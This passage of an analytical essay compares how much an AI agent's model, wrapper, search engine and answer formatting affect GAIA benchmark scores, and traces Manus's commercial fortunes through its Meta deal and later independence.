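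The conclusion doesn't follow either. Anyone could pay to use Claude, including the people who copied Manus. A shared model may account for most of an agent's performance, but it can't explain why one competitor's agent does better than another's. If the wrapper added nothing, Manus would have had no technical edge apart from its fine-tuned models, and OpenManus running on Claude should have come close to matching it. The best available check is to change one part of an agent and keep the rest fixed.

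### Changing one part at a time

*JoyAgent-JDGenie*, by researchers at JD.com, swaps models and search engines in the company's own system. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) runs a range of models through Open Deep Research, Hugging Face's copy of OpenAI's agent. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent of the same name and tests it with some parts switched off. The table gives the lowest and highest GAIA scores for each kind of change. Its third row compares separate systems from JoyAgent's list of rivals.

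| What changed | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in Open Deep Research | 19.4% | 62.8% | 43.4 |
| Model in JoyAgent | 55.8% (GPT-4.1) | 75.2% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 19.4 |
| Wrapper, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8% (TapeAgents) | 74.5% (MiroFlow) | 18.7 |
| Search engine in JoyAgent | 58.8% (Bing) | 75.2% (Google) | 16.4 |
| Final formatting in MiroFlow, running on GPT-5 | 59.6% (without) | 73.9% (with) | 14.3 |

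The model made the biggest difference in Open Deep Research, but Kapoor and colleagues deliberately included cheap models. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. A developer building a rival to Manus would not have seriously considered the weakest of them. The range of models tested in JoyAgent is closer to the choice a developer faced in 2025, and there the model mattered about as much as the wrapper did in the third row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68.3% in JoyAgent. The JD.com team cautioned that its agents write their actions as code, so its comparison favors models that are good at programming.

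The effect of the model also depends heavily on the benchmark. In MiroFlow, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer GPT-5 scored about the same on GAIA's validation set, at 73.1% and 71.9%. But on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find on the web, GPT-5 scored 63.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 33.2%.

The wrappers in the third row differ in the models they use as well as in their code. JoyAgent's list gives their models as "Claude-3-7 etc.", which may include several others. MiroFlow calls on OpenAI's o3 for difficult reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro for video and GPT-4o for audio, so other models could account for some of what looks like a better wrapper. These extra models probably don't explain much of MiroFlow's score, though. When Su and colleagues replaced them with open models, the GPT-5 version's score dropped only from 71.9% to 70.3%.

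JoyAgent's score depended partly on its search engine, which is neither the model nor something the wrapper's developers wrote. Switching from Google to Bing lowered its score by 16 points, almost as much as switching from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-4.1. Combining Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo gave 68.5%, worse than using Google alone. The JD.com team suspected that Google did best because the service it used could filter results by date and place, which GAIA questions often require.

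A program marks GAIA's answers, so an agent can find the right number and still lose the point by putting it in a sentence. Su and colleagues had o3 rewrite MiroFlow's final response to fit the question's instructions, and this alone raised the score by 14 points. Most users would barely notice the change, so a good part of the gap between two wrappers on GAIA may come from formatting details that affect the score but make little difference to users.

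### How much could be chance

Suppose an agent would answer 70% of all GAIA-style questions correctly. On a random sample of 165 questions, the size of the validation set, its score would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 165), or about 3.6 percentage points. The agent would therefore score between 63% and 77% about 95% of the time.

The margin of error on the difference between two agents would be about 10 points if they were tested on separate samples. It is somewhat smaller when both answer the same questions, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. By this standard, the gaps between TapeAgents and MiroFlow and between Google and Bing are real. But OAgents, another open-source system based mainly on Claude 3.7, scored 66.7%, which is too close to OWL's 69.1% to show that OAgents is worse. Even JoyAgent's seven-point improvement from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 is less certain than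 it looks.

The scores have other problems besides chance. Developers usually report their own, and Su and colleagues warned that some open-source frameworks are hard to reproduce and that some published results are ambiguous. Scores also differ slightly between sources. Su and colleagues list OWL at 69.7% rather than 69.1%, and their own average for MiroFlow with Claude 3.7 is 73.1% over three runs, compared with 74.5% in JoyAgent's list.

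The same paper lists Manus at 73.3%, almost exactly MiroFlow's score, so open-source developers did eventually match the result that made Manus famous. They did so within about seven months of Manus's launch, since JoyAgent's list, dated October 2025, already included MiroFlow. But MiroFlow's developers had a newer version of Claude than the one Manus launched with, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress was their own work.

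### Three wrappers and five models

Starace ran the closest thing to a controlled test, with hypotheses registered in advance. The test ran five models in three wrappers on the 139 validation questions in GAIA's Levels 1 and 2, with three attempts at each question.

The simplest wrapper was a standard ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater design, a planner listed the next steps, an actor carried them out with tools, and a rater either accepted the answer or sent it back with a reason. In the plan-first design, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then started again with a fresh context that contained the plan. These are the Level 2 scores, leaving out runs affected by a software fault:

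| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher than Opus 4.7 with the ReAct loop, but the two are level with the plan-first design. No fixed share of those 21 points can be credited to the model, because the gap appears in only one of the two wrappers. Kapoor and colleagues saw something similar on a benchmark of website tasks, where Claude models did better with Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, a rival package.

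The model still limits what a wrapper can do. Haiku's best score is lower than the worst score of any other model in the table. But the best scores of the three strongest models are within four points of each other. A company choosing among those three would have gained more on these questions by finding the right wrapper than the right model.

Starace had predicted that wrappers would matter less as models improved. On Level 1 this was true within Anthropic's family, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. There was no such trend on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of any model. GPT-5.5 was the least sensitive overall, with a gap of 4 points on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2.

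The 28-point gap for Opus should be treated with caution, because the ReAct agent had different tools from the other two designs. Those two planning designs had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differ by only one point. The differences are also small for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, but Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater and Gemini scored 11 points higher without it. So the structure of the loop matters for some models, but most of Opus's gap could be due to the ReAct agent's web browser.

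The software fault ended 314 runs, all of them on Claude models in the two planning designs, when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its published software couldn't read. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves Opus's gap to 14 points. Starace preferred to leave them out. But the fault tended to occur after the wrapper had trimmed earlier steps from a long context, so the lost runs may have been on harder questions than average, and leaving them out could make the planning designs look better than they are. The true gap is probably between the two figures. Half of the 30 combinations of model, wrapper and level were incomplete, all with Claude models.

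Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. A written plan may replace some of the thinking a model would otherwise do before acting. If so, the gaps would be smaller in normal use. This is uncertain, because Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of their 36 comparisons.

A gap of this size isn't unusual, however. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems on a software-repair benchmark with a basic setup and 62.2% with a more carefully developed one. Manus launched on a version of that model.

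Wrappers affect cost as well as accuracy. On Level 2, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and plan-first agents averaged six. The cost of a correct answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with the plan-first design to $1.20 for Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater design. In the website tests by Kapoor and colleagues, one combination of model and wrapper cost $171 to run and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Such differences are a nuisance for a hobbyist who runs OpenManus a few times a week, but they can determine whether a company with millions of users makes money.

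### What customers and investors paid for

None of these tests covers the product layer. The only evidence on that is commercial, and the early evidence favors Manus. In April 2025, a month after OpenManus was released for free, the venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million in Manus, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by December, eight months after launching. Meta then agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

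Manus customers were paying for virtual computers, which the open-source copies didn't include. OpenManus ran on the user's own computer. AdTech Today's *Manus Joins Meta For Next Era Of Innovation* repeats the company's figures of more than 147 trillion tokens processed and over 80 million virtual computers created.

The token figure also suggests how much of the money went to the companies that made the models. At the Claude Sonnet prices that Ji quoted, 147 trillion input tokens would cost about $44 million if all came from the cache and $441 million if none did. Manus surely didn't use Sonnet for everything, and it may have negotiated discounts. But the higher figure is more than four times its annual revenue, so a company in Manus's position could have gone bankrupt without good caching. Caching is part of the wrapper, but it doesn't affect GAIA scores.

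Manus also got faster, which addressed one of the main complaints from its first testers. In October 2025, Manus announced that the average task took just under four minutes, down from 15 in April, and credited a rebuilt engine. Newer models and more computing power may also have helped, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail to separate their effects from the engine's.

In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered Meta and Manus to cancel their deal, and Meta began separating the two businesses in June. Manus announced in August that it would become independent again, and warned that it would have to delete some users' data from 29 December 2025 onward to satisfy regulators. TechNode's *Manus says it will resume operating as an independent company* (2026) reported that those users had until 23 August to make a backup, which they could restore two days later. Manus declared the separation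 complete on 1 September.

On 8 October, Butterfly Effect said that it had raised more than US$500 million (S$639 million) in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Tencent and other existing investors also took part. Deutscher put the reported valuation at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had offered. The $4 billion figure comes from a September Bloomberg report on the deal's expected value.

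The agent they were investing in was very different from the one OpenManus had copied. Manus 2.0, released on 28 September, runs on a new wrapper called Cascade, which brings in specialized tools only when a project needs them. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in one test by the company, Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, took 28.2% less time and cost 32% less. These are all measures of efficiency, whereas the company had presented Manus eighteen months earlier with a table of benchmark scores.

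Most of the other new features belong to the product layer. Users can rent a cloud computer that keeps running while their own is off, and they can set tasks to start when an email arrives. A separate app, Cue, gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet, with a spending limit that the user sets. A programmer could write the code for much of this fairly quickly, but running it for the public also means making arrangements with phone companies and payment providers and dealing with fraud, none of which comes with open-source code.

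This is reasonable evidence that the product layer is worth something, but it can't show how much. Most people on Manus's long waiting list joined before they could have known whether the product worked. Some of its later revenue probably came from that early fame, and some of the valuation from investors' general enthusiasm for AI. A fair test would need a hosted version of OpenManus that was as fast and well supported as Manus but without a famous name.

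Meta's next move suggests that a large company can reproduce the product layer too. After losing Manus, Meta put more effort into building its own agent, and in September 2026 it launched Muse, which, as Constantin noted, quickly rose to the top of the app store charts. But Meta could advertise Muse to the billions of people who already use its other apps, so Muse's popularity may be due as much to Meta's reach as to the agent's quality.
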